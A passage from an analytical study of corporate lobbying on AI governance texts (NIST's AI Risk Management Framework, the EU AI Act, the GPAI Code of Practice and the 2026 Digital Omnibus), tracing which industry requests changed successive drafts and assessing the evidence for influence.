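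These commenters are all companies or their associations, though, so the comparison cannot show whether NIST would have treated a charity's corrections the same way. An analyst could test that by coding the comments of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which also responded to the second draft. NIST also added a sentence saying that the use of training data should follow copyright law, a point that AI developers had little reason to request. The Recording Industry Association of America commented on both drafts and is an obvious possible source, so its comments are worth checking too.

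### From the 2021 request to the final text

Earlier stages of the consultation provide weaker baselines. In July 2021 there was no draft, only a notice with twelve questions and a list of eight attributes that the framework should have. IBM called the attributes appropriate and sufficient. If a later text kept them, that would not be evidence of IBM's influence, because NIST had written them before IBM commented.

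IBM also suggested definitions, including one of explainability as a system's ability to give people an understandable explanation of its predictions. In the final text, NIST defined explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, and used "interpretability" for the meaning of its output. IBM wanted robustness to be a separate principle, but NIST treated it as part of whether a system is valid and reliable.

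The trade secrets request took longer to appear. IBM made it in 2021, but the second draft's section on transparency did not mention it, and the final version did. That delay weakens the case that IBM's 2021 letter caused the change. More likely, someone raised the issue again in the last round, or officials reconsidered it themselves. The comments from autumn 2022 would show whether anyone raised it then.

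Researchers at UC Berkeley responded to the same request by asking NIST to keep its focus on harms to society as a whole, including global catastrophic risks. The second draft said that development and deployment should stop while catastrophic risks are present. The final version kept this, but it lets organisations resume once they have "managed" the risks, where the draft had said "mitigated". Amazon had not asked for any change to that passage. The researchers got much of what they wanted, but they had thanked NIST for already giving these issues substantial attention, so their preference attainment is as hard to interpret as Amazon's.

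The timing of comments also mattered. ITI began asking for an incident-response function at the concept-paper stage, when the structure was still open, and acknowledged by the second draft that adding one would significantly alter the framework. Amazon, which is not on the list for the first draft, commented after the structure had largely settled and asked mostly for changes to sentences. Its success rate was high partly because changes of that kind were still possible in September 2022.

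NIST did not have to answer the comments, so the public record lacks NIST's explanation of its choices. A Freedom of Information Act request for marked-up drafts from October to December 2022 would be the most direct way to find out who supplied the wording on roles and whether anyone at NIST had already planned to drop the comparison between AI and human bias.

### How far a voluntary framework can stand for a rule

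NIST had more reason to accommodate companies than a regulator writing a binding rule would, because a voluntary framework has no effect if firms ignore it. NIST's 2021 announcement described a consensus-driven process that it hoped would encourage wide adoption. Accepting a company's preferred phrase is an easy way to make the company more likely to use the document, and it takes no legal right away from anyone. Amazon's 7 out of 10 is therefore probably higher than it would have scored on a binding rule with the same subject.

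Firms also have less reason to contest a voluntary recommendation they dislike, because they can decline to follow it. Amazon's silence on the Core could mean that it had no objection, or that it did not think the Core worth contesting. Silence on a binding list of duties would be much better evidence of acceptance.

Voluntary wording can end up in law. Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022), a law firm's commentary, notes that earlier NIST frameworks had served as a basis for state and federal regulations, including New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies. If a state used the AI framework this way, the sentence on shared responsibility could affect how a court or regulator divides blame between Amazon and its customers. A firm that expected this would have good reason to care about the explanatory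 text in Part 1, since lawyers use such passages to interpret the rest.

Changes to a voluntary text are also easier to reverse. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and NIST has since been preparing a revised version. One of the Core's categories is about prioritising workforce diversity, equity and inclusion in managing AI risks, so the revision is likely to change Part 2. The January 2023 text is the baseline for measuring the changes companies request in this revision.

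## Comparing the 2020 consultation with the EU AI Act

Companies that answered the EU's 2020 consultation had no draft to amend, unlike the commenters on NIST's second draft, so an analyst has to compare broad positions rather than search the AI Act for the companies' wording. The 2020 answers give some guide to the rules on high-risk systems but none to the rules on general-purpose AI, which put the whole law at risk in late 2023.

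### Sorting 326 position papers by keyword

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, makes the most direct comparison. It compares the position papers that respondents attached to the consultation with the final Act and with the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which was the subject of the consultation. Of 440 papers, Lake kept the 326 that were in English and long enough to code. These criteria don't depend on a paper's content, but they probably favour international companies over national organisations such as the Austrian trade union federation, whose paper was excluded.

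The thesis borrows from the Advocacy Coalition Framework, a theory that groups participants in a policy dispute by shared beliefs instead of by type of organisation. The coding had four steps:

1. A program split each paper into sentences and searched them for listed words. "Fundamental rights" put a sentence under the rights theme, "prosperity" under innovation and "conformity" under standards.
2. Each match had a weight, usually 2 or 3, and explicit demands weighed more than descriptions. If several words matched, the program kept the heaviest.
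3. The program added up the weights for each theme and adjusted for length, which gave every paper a profile.
4. A clustering algorithm sorted similar profiles into six groups.

Lake calls the groups coalitions but does not suggest that their members worked together. Lake compares each coalition with an official text using cosine similarity, (a·b)/(|a||b|), where a and b are their lists of theme scores. The result is 1 if both divide their attention between themes in the same proportions and 0 if they have no theme in common. Every coalition was less similar to the Act than to the White Paper, so the finding is about which coalition's similarity fell least.

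| Coalition | Members | Emphasis | Loss of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical governance (the largest) | Companies and universities most prominent; also NGOs, public authorities and standards bodies | Standards, certification, risk assessment | Smallest |
| General or mixed | Fairly even mix | No dominant theme | Second smallest |
| Rights | 43.5% NGOs; business and universities about 14.5% each | Fundamental rights, discrimination, democratic accountability | Intermediate |
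| Medical and sectoral safety | Medical associations, health technology firms, patient groups | Patient safety, fit with existing sector rules | Larger than for rights |
| Innovation and competitiveness | Start-ups, business associations, some public bodies | Support for innovation, supervised testing | Among the two largest |
| Industry | 41.9% companies, 27.9% business associations | Proportionality, legal certainty, workable compliance | Among the two largest |

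Companies appear in every group, so there was no single industry position in 2020. A manufacturer interested in certification could have more in common with a university than with a start-up seeking investment.

Between the White Paper and the Act, the theme of governance and regulation gained by far the most weight. Biometrics, security and migration, and prohibitions also gained, while innovation, liability, risk and safety, trust, and the effects on society lost weight. Lake concludes that institutional filtering explains the pattern better than lobbying does. Demands that officials could phrase as workable duties survived better than broad claims about values or growth, whoever made them. Rights claims survived where officials could turn them into bans or requirements for human oversight. Innovation survived mainly in specific instruments such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies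 test systems under official supervision.

### How much the keywords can show

The gain for governance may partly reflect how drafters of an EU regulation write "this Regulation" to refer to the law itself, because the program assigned sentences containing "governance", "regulation" or "regulatory" to that theme. Lake removed boilerplate before coding but does not say whether that included this phrase.

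A simplified case with two themes shows how much repeated mentions of "this Regulation" could affect the comparison. Suppose the White Paper gives governance and rights equal weight, while one coalition weights them 3 to 1 and another 1 to 3. Both coalitions then have a similarity of 0.89 to the White Paper. If the repeated mentions push the ratio in the Act to 4 to 1, the governance coalition's similarity rises to 1.00 and the rights coalition's falls to 0.54, even if the Act protects rights exactly as the White Paper promised.

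The themes, like topic models, show which subjects a submission discusses but not what position it takes on them. One example in the thesis counts as a belief about markets because it mentions the Catalan Competition Authority. In another, the biometrics company IDEMIA wants citizens to hear about the benefits of facial recognition.

When a company persuades officials to drop a duty, it leaves no words in the law for a program to find. This weakens Lake's argument against capture, which is that the industry coalition, with its rich members, lost more similarity than most. Companies were also prominent in the technical governance coalition, which lost the least.

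The thesis compares only two official texts, four years apart, so it cannot date the change. Lake writes that the pattern already appears in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but did not analyse the proposal. Coding it would be useful because filtering predicts that the emphasis changed when officials first wrote the policy as law, whereas a change after 2021 would make lobbying a more plausible explanation. Respondents in 2020 were also answering the White Paper, so their papers followed its subjects and were likely to be somewhat less similar to any later text.

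Research on the same consultation gives another reason for caution about automated coding. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model score 348 submissions for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainable AI. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, but the scores correlated only weakly with the same respondents' questionnaire ratings (0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability). Business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in their ratings. The model measured how prominent a concern was in the text, while the questionnaire measured how strong it was, so both could be right. Keyword rules, though a different method, can also be perfectly repeatable without measuring what respondents believe. Lake checked samples of coded sentences by hand but does not report how many were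 correct.

The thesis is also inconsistent about how much text the rules captured, giving about 9% of sentences in one place and a median of roughly half in an appendix. Lake acknowledges that the method misses positions put in precise legal language and cannot establish cause. The thesis, the work of one student, is useful for showing which respondents stressed the same subjects in 2020, and others can inspect its rules. It is a weak test of filtering because almost any law will contain more about supervision and procedure than the policy paper before it. A stronger test would trace equally concrete demands from companies and charities through the drafts.

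### Which industry positions became law

The list of six possible requirements in the Commission's 2020 questionnaire was the best predictor of the Act's high-risk rules. Five became duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, which business had rated lowest in the data from Tallberg and colleagues. Business had rated the sixth, clear liability and safety rules, highest, but the Act leaves compensation to other laws.

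| Industry position in 2020 | Commission's White Paper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory rules should focus on high-risk uses | Already proposed | Largely adopted, along with bans and some transparency duties |
| Companies should assess their own systems | Leaned towards outside bodies and testing centres | Adopted for most uses on the high-risk list |
| Assessment should fit existing product rules, as for medical devices | Already proposed | Adopted in principle |
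| Sellers should not face strict liability | Left open | Not settled in the Act; a separate 2024 directive extended strict product liability to software |

The risk-based approach is the position most often credited to industry, but it is poor evidence of influence because the Commission had adopted it before companies replied. Self-assessment is better evidence. The White Paper suggested that member states could entrust checks to designated bodies, and that testing centres could carry out independent audits. In 2021 the Commission proposed that most providers of systems for listed sensitive uses check their own systems, and the final Act kept that rule. Some biometric systems still need an outside assessment, as do products that already required one.

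Companies had argued against compulsory outside testing. CompTIA, a technology trade association, warned in its 2020 paper of "a significant backlog for the newly established testing centers". The warning was self-interested but plausible, since few organisations then knew how to audit AI. Officials were also familiar with self-assessment from EU product law. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), the Commission first designed the Act as product-safety law, and Parliament added a fundamental rights agenda against the Commission's wishes. The text moved towards industry's position on testing, but expert advice and the Commission's usual approach to product law could each explain the change.

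### The issue that nobody could predict

In 2020 and 2021, officials assumed that an AI system had an intended purpose, such as sorting job applications, and that this purpose determined its risk. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for such models, and the EU institutions then repeatedly changed their approach.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
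|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia | Outside the Act unless it has a regulated purpose or becomes part of a regulated system |
| June 2022 | Council draft under France | Some high-risk duties apply before release, unless the provider rules out all high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council position under Czechia | Duties postponed to later Commission legislation; the exemption stays |
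| June 2023 | Parliament position | Separate duties for "foundation models", including open ones |
| 20 November 2023 | Commission compromise | Stricter duties above 10²⁶ training operations |
| December 2023 | Final agreement | Two tiers, with a threshold of 10²⁵ |

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just before the Council settled its position. Parliament responded to the new systems with the strictest text. It would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce risks, check their data and document their models. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. In its 2022 paper, OpenAI had tried to widen an exemption for providers that excluded high-risk uses, but Parliament deleted the exemption.

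In October 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed extra duties for the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy objected on 9 November to any binding rules for foundation models. Ten days later they published a joint paper proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The three countries have nearly half the EU's population, so with one more government they could have blocked the law. Time was also short, because Spain's term ended in December and Parliament faced elections the following June.

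The final Act has binding rules for both tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also document the model and inform companies that build on it, though providers of most open-source models are exempt from these two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

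Whether companies won depends on the baseline, as in any measure of preference attainment. They gained a great deal compared with Parliament's text, because the duty to assess and reduce risks now covers only the upper tier, but they lost compared with the 2021 proposal. Lowering the threshold for the upper tier from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in the final round also made the law stricter. Corporate Europe Observatory noted in March 2024 that only GPT-4 met the threshold, but developers have since trained many larger models, so the upper tier has grown without any change in the law.

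### Who softened the rules

During the negotiations, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in Social Europe that large American companies played the main role in the lobbying, with support from "an unexpected corner", European start-ups. A Lisbon master's thesis, *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), provides further evidence for this view from anonymous interviews with seven national representatives in the Council. One linked the postponement of the general-purpose rules directly to company lobbying. Two others said the companies had influenced the discussion without getting everything they wanted.

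The dates are consistent with this account of the Council's position, which governments settled four months before Mistral was founded. Padeiro also credits the companies with the Act's tiered approach to risk, but that claim does not hold because the White Paper already contained this approach.

By March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory had concluded that two start-ups, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, tipped the balance in the last six months. It counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. The company's founder also attended a cabinet retreat. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models, and the German government adopted this argument. Mistral had 22 employees when its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department, and was invited to dinner with President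 Macron. Its chief lobbyist was the former digital minister Cédric O. Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's called it "fine".

An undergraduate thesis at Peking University also gives smaller European firms the main role. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, used process tracing on the period from June 2022 to December 2023 and tested three reasons why start-ups might have succeeded where American companies had failed:

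- **Exclusive access to their own governments.** Wang accepts this, having found few records of American companies lobbying national governments directly.
- **Different arguments or tactics.** Wang rejects this because both groups warned that strict rules would harm European competitiveness, and both used private meetings and the press.
- **Greater credibility.** Wang partly accepts this. The start-ups supplied no better technical information, but governments saw them as representatives of European technological independence. The evidence is indirect.

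The claim of exclusive access is the weakest part of the argument. National officials did not have to record their meetings, so a lack of records proves little. Padeiro's interviewees describe frequent direct lobbying by American companies, including repeated calls from Google to private phone numbers, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that American chief executives met heads of state. Wang's other explanation, that governments were more willing to believe a domestic company, fits the evidence better.

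The timing supports the view that start-ups influenced the French and German governments in the autumn of 2023. American lobbying of Parliament peaked in March, yet Parliament adopted its strict text in June. The two governments hardened their position after months of contact with Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But they also had their own reasons. In April 2023, before the meetings that Corporate Europe Observatory counted, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended that the ministry raise its profile in AI. If ministers already wanted a national champion, they may have needed little persuading.

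The explanations are harder to tell apart from the content of the final deal. Microsoft and Mistral both wanted stricter rules to cover only the most powerful models, so the compute threshold could be a success for either. Both opposed publishing information about training data, but the law requires a summary of it. The partial exemption for open-source models suited Mistral, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* reports that Macron lobbied openly for it. But Meta also publishes its models, and the German non-profit LAION had campaigned for open source too.

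Corporate Europe Observatory also relays a suggestion that American companies lobbied less late in the talks because Mistral was doing their "dirty work", which would combine the two accounts. But Microsoft was still sending negotiators detailed recommendations in mid-October, which suggests that American companies had not left the lobbying entirely to Mistral.

The two studies that favour the start-ups are not independent either, since Wang relies partly on reports by Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner organisations. Both establish that the companies had access to government, which then took a position close to theirs. Neither includes a draft or email in which an official adopts a company's request. Aleph Alpha's papers to the German economy ministry are now public, so the next step would be to request the successive drafts of the joint paper and check whether and when the company's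 arguments entered them.

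## Comparing industry demands with the EU code of practice and the Digital Omnibus

The December 2023 deal on the AI Act described the duties for general-purpose AI only briefly and left the detail to a code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, links the thin wording to the late arrival of general-purpose AI in the negotiations. Independent experts published three drafts of the code before the final text of July 2025, and they explained many of their changes in the second. An analyst can therefore check industry requests against the changes from one draft to the next, as with NIST's drafts. For the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act itself in 2026, an analyst can do the same with the Commission's proposal and the text that Parliament and the Council agreed.

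### Who could speak to the drafters

Providers of general-purpose models can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the underlying duties either way. The code is one way to demonstrate compliance. On its official page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would give them.

To draft the code, the Commission appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They started from 427 answers to a consultation that closed in September 2024. They published the first draft on 14 November, according to the CSIS think-tank commentary *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and gave participants two weeks to comment. Comments on the second draft were due on 15 January 2025. The third draft appeared on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March, according to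 *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) by BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the final text came out on 10 July.

About 1,000 people took part, but not on equal terms. The Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. It reports that companies developing general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations attended working groups and crowded plenary meetings, where they typed questions into an app, voted for other people's questions and could not unmute themselves. Participants said that the organisers never shared the minutes of the developers' workshops,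 although they had committed to. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. According to a participant from the free-expression group Article 19, officials told them that only minor changes were possible by then.

A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had used the same channels, according to Kroet's Euronews report, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contradicts the second claim. It offered dedicated workshops to developers and government representatives, but said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society and other industries to additional ones. Developers know which tests they can run, which is an ordinary reason to consult them separately. Google, however, told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders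 "heavily outweighed" the developers. Those stakeholders did outnumber the developers, but they did not have greater access.

The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge of the code, also hired three outside organisations to help. One was CEPS, the think tank that analysed the 2024 consultation on definitions. Its paying members included Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Another, the consultancy Wavestone, had a contract with Microsoft to help French companies adopt its AI assistant. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could compromise the contractors. Nobody has shown that the summaries were slanted, and checking would require comparing them with the original comments.

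### Three disputed items, draft by draft

The table follows one risk, one kind of testing and one copyright measure through the four versions of the code. The drafters changed many other passages, so the table does not show how much the code changed overall.

| Item | What developers wanted | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, for comment by January 2025 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
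|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Make it optional | All signatories must treat it as a systemic risk | Still mandatory, but a separate optional list appears | Optional | Not among the four named risks; signatories must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Outside testing before release | No strict mandate | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Required only under stated conditions | Narrower | Required, with two exceptions |
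| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | No duty to prove compliance | Due diligence | Due diligence, with reasonable efforts to obtain assurances and check samples | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No such commitment |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. After the second draft, Google and Microsoft sent papers to member governments asking for the discrimination risk to become optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they made the request in identical words. The third draft made it optional. The second draft had not, so the timing is consistent with the companies having influenced the change. The identical wording is good evidence that the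 two rivals worked together or used the same source, but it does not show that the drafters relied on their papers.

The drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this a narrow interpretation and pointed out that a recital of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Both readings have support in the text. The change is therefore weaker evidence of capture than the timing suggests, though it did benefit developers by removing a test they would otherwise have had to run.

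Companies objected to the list of risks for different reasons. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, complained about the risks selected in both the first and third drafts. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, the company welcomed regular updates to the code because they would let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

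Moving a risk to the optional list also weakened other parts of the code. Civil society groups warned in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that outside assessors would examine only the risks developers had identified. Developers could also argue that they need not tell companies building on their models about optional risks they had not selected.

### Changes that the drafters explained

The drafters' note on testing before release in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers objected to a strict mandate, arguing that few qualified assessors existed, that outside testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could turn into a system of official approval. Other respondents wanted stricter rules, with compulsory testing before every release.

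The drafters then required outside assessors for a given risk only if a developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment if it explained why. Developers could also disagree with an assessor's recommendations if they recorded the disagreement.

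Unlike in the NIST case, the officials' own document connects the comments to the change. But it does not identify individual companies, and the drafters presented the result as a compromise between developers, who had asked for less testing, and civil society, which had asked for more. The new conditions lay between the first draft and a purely voluntary measure.

The second draft contains other concessions of the same kind. Under the first draft, the safety report that a developer sent to the AI Office had to match the one it used for its own decisions. Some respondents argued that legal departments would then demand approval before staff could research serious risks, and the drafters removed the requirement. They also clarified that developers did not need outside authorisation to release a model. The argument about legal departments is an example of expert advice that also benefits the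 adviser, since it raises a plausible side effect that an official might not foresee and spares the company from disclosing internal documents.

But the drafters also made some passages stricter. Few respondents had objected to outside testing after release, and the drafters expanded that measure, adding legal protection for researchers who test a model in good faith. In response to requests for concrete measures, they specified how well developers should protect unreleased models from theft.

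The third draft narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation and dropped the code's performance indicators, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) from LexisNexis, a legal news service. The indicators had included numerical targets, such as setting an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks a developer identified, so without them inspectors have fewer measurable targets to check. The final code made outside evaluation the general rule again, except where a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions resemble conditions in the second draft, so developers largely kept what they had gained between the first and second drafts.

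### What changed on copyright

Industry lobbied hardest on copyright. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called the code's copyright chapter "make or break" in a paper to the Swedish government. Google and Microsoft complained that the measures in the code's second draft would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law".

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the third draft gave in to many of these demands by turning obligations into encouragements. The second draft only partly supports this. It required "copyright due diligence" when a developer acquired a dataset from somebody else, but this meant only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain assurances and check random samples, and the draft expressly ruled out a work-by-work check. The third draft weakened this already limited duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information."

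The group also compares the second draft's ban on infringing uses with the third draft's reasonable efforts to prevent infringing output, but these measures cover different things. Developers would put the ban in their terms of use, so it constrained customers. A separate measure in the second draft covered output, and under it developers would make their "best efforts" to stop models from reproducing protected works. The group should have compared best efforts with reasonable efforts, which is a smaller change.

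The final code still moved much closer to what developers wanted on datasets. It covers data that developers' own web crawlers collect, and signatories must keep those crawlers away from piracy sites. It contains no commitment to check datasets that others compiled. Open Future, a digital policy non-profit, had warned that the third draft would leave the downloading of pirated books outside the code. The gap matters because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta used LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books, to train Llama 3.

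### Meta's confidential paper and the decision to sign

Early in 2025, Meta wrote in a confidential paper that the code's second draft was "regulatory overreach" and posed "a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". On 4 February its head of international affairs, Joel Kaplan, publicly called the code "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). The passages that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes from the confidential paper are too general to compare with individual measures, unlike Google's and Microsoft's requests.

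Meta said it would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Such threats give companies leverage over a voluntary code, which has little use if the largest developers reject it. One civil society participant told the investigators that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

| Decision on the final code | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others |
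| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Google and Meta had both questioned the code, but Google accepted the final text and Meta did not. Google's doubts therefore look like a bargaining position it was willing to give up. Meta either meant its threat or wanted more concessions than the drafters would make. InsideHook's *Meta Pushes Back Against the EU’s AI Code of Practice* quotes a July statement in which Kaplan repeated that the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI accepted the chapter on the most dangerous models but not those on transparency and copyright. That choice is better evidence of its priorities than a full signature or a refusal would be.

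Signing the code of practice is stronger evidence of a concession than a statement in a submission, although signing required less change from a company that already tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

### The Omnibus proposal beside the lobbying papers

DigitalEurope, whose members include the large American technology companies, published detailed recommendations for simplifying the AI Act in June 2025. The Commission opened its call for evidence in September and presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November. In January 2026, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, which sets eight proposed changes, three of which concern the AI Act, beside passages from lobbying papers.

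| Proposed change to the AI Act | Requests that the groups matched with it | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| A provider that declares a listed system not to be high-risk no longer has to register it | DOT Europe: the same change. DigitalEurope: abolish registration and the databases altogether | Complete for DOT Europe, partial for DigitalEurope |
| High-risk rules start later | CCIA and DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards or guidance appear. Meta: pause the Act | Partial |
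| More AI systems may use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias | Google and ITI: extend the permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models | Close |

The registration change is the clearest match. Registration in a public database was the main way for outsiders to learn that a company had used the exemption for listed systems that do only limited work. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, asked to end this registration duty, and the Commission proposed doing so. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the databases, whereas the Commission proposed to keep them for systems that count as high-risk. The groups nevertheless describe the proposal as completely in line with DigitalEurope's position too.

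The associations had asked for at least 12 months' notice with no final date. In its 2026 report on the lists of banned and high-risk uses, the European Commission instead said that the rules for listed uses would start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027.

The third change concerns sensitive data, such as a person's race, health or political beliefs. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use this data to correct bias where "strictly necessary". The proposal lowered that test to "necessary", according to MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law-firm commentary, and extended the permission to other systems. The campaign groups' heading for this change, "Using your sensitive data to train AI", is broader than the text, because the permission covers only detecting and correcting bias. The sentence they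 quote as the change applies only to high-risk systems, and the extension to other systems is in the next paragraph of the same article.

Early in 2025, Google wanted the code to treat discrimination as an optional risk. That autumn, it told the Commission that wider use of sensitive data would reduce the risk of AI "perpetuating or amplifying societal discrimination", whatever a system's risk category. The two positions can be reconciled, because a risk that all models share is not specific to the most capable ones. Still, Google acknowledged the risk to support a permission it wanted, after resisting a duty based on the same risk.

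All the industry quotations on the AI Act come from public feedback on the Commission's website. Someone who read those submissions in October 2025 could have named the three changes before the Commission proposed them.

The other five changes concern data protection and online privacy, including a looser definition of personal data and more freedom to train AI on it. The groups attribute seven of the eight changes to large technology companies or their associations. For the eighth, on decisions made entirely by computers, they write that lobbying by insurers seems to have been "decisive", though their evidence is a single passage from Insurance Europe. One of the seven attributions is also doubtful. Google had asked the German government to let companies refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies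 refuse people who abuse the right to make such requests, a change the German government had supported.

### What the matching leaves out

The groups started from changes that the Commission had proposed and looked for companies that wanted them. They did not count requests that the Commission refused, so a company that made 50 requests and won three would look as successful as one that made three and won them all.

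In its paper *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), which the Estonian justice ministry registered on 18 December, Meta complained that the Commission "only offers limited adjustments" and summarised its position on the AI Act in five requests.

| Meta's request | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| Pause the whole Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, with high-risk rules from 2 August 2028 | Delays the high-risk rules and one labelling duty only |
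| Require regulators to promote innovation and report on it yearly | Nothing |
| Keep the wider permission to use sensitive data against bias | Included |
| Treat companies of different sizes alike when setting penalties | Opposite: extends lighter treatment to somewhat larger firms |
| Give the AI Office sole supervision of AI on the largest platforms, including internal tools | Included, without the words on internal tools |

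The Commission had met two of the five requests, one of them with a small omission. Meta's complaint is not neutral evidence, because a company that wants more has reason to play down what it has received, but the list of refusals is specific enough to check. On penalties, the Commission proposed a change that Meta opposed and that the campaign groups do not discuss.

They also leave out changes that other companies wanted. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, a summary of the proposal, mentions the end of a compulsory template for plans to monitor products after sale. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, wrote that several proposals met its demands, including an end to registration for exempted systems, a start date that depended on support being ready, and a lighter duty to train staff in AI. The European AI Forum, which represents start-ups and small companies, filed *Digital Omnibus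 (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) during the consultation. The day after the proposal, it wrote in *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) that the Commission had included many of its requests.

These statements weaken the claim that the Commission was serving "Big Tech" in particular, but not the claim that it was serving industry. The associations may also have exaggerated, since a lobby group has reason to tell its members that it succeeded.

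The Commission had its own reason for the delay and might have proposed it without any lobbying. Companies with stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply in August 2026, but the technical standards they needed were missing, and the Commission did not publish even draft guidelines on high-risk systems until that May. This does not explain the end of registration, because a company that has already assessed its system does not need a standard to enter it in a database. Registration is therefore the best of the three changes to examine for industry influence.

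For a fairer test, an analyst would list every request about the AI Act in the submissions, from NGOs as well as companies, before reading the proposal, and then mark each one as met, partly met or refused. The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that tracks corporate conduct, took the simpler step of inviting eight of the companies and associations to respond to the analysis. Meta did not reply, according to the Centre's *Meta did not respond*.

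### The text agreed in 2026

Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus in June 2026, and it came into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Legislators replaced the Commission's conditional start with fixed dates. High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for systems inside products, which already had until August 2027 under the Act.

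In December 2025 Meta wanted every high-risk rule to start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 24 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for systems inside products. Compared with the original Act, it got two-thirds of the delay it wanted for stand-alone systems and all of it for products. But Meta's paper was a response to the Commission's November proposal, so that proposal is the right baseline. Legislators kept the proposal's latest date for stand-alone systems, so Meta gained nothing on those.

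It is harder to judge whether the associations got what they asked for. The fixed date of December 2027 would have given them the 12 months' notice they wanted if the standards had appeared in December 2026. Each month of delay beyond that shortens the notice by a month. The fixed date also replaced the conditional start that KIBV had welcomed, though it gave companies a date they could plan for.

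| Demand | Who made it | Outcome in the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules | CCIA, DigitalEurope, Meta, smaller companies' associations | Met, with fixed dates |
| Pause the rules for general-purpose models too | Meta | Refused |
| Wider use of sensitive data against bias | Google, ITI, Meta | Met at least in part |
| A larger role for the AI Office | Meta | Met at least in part |
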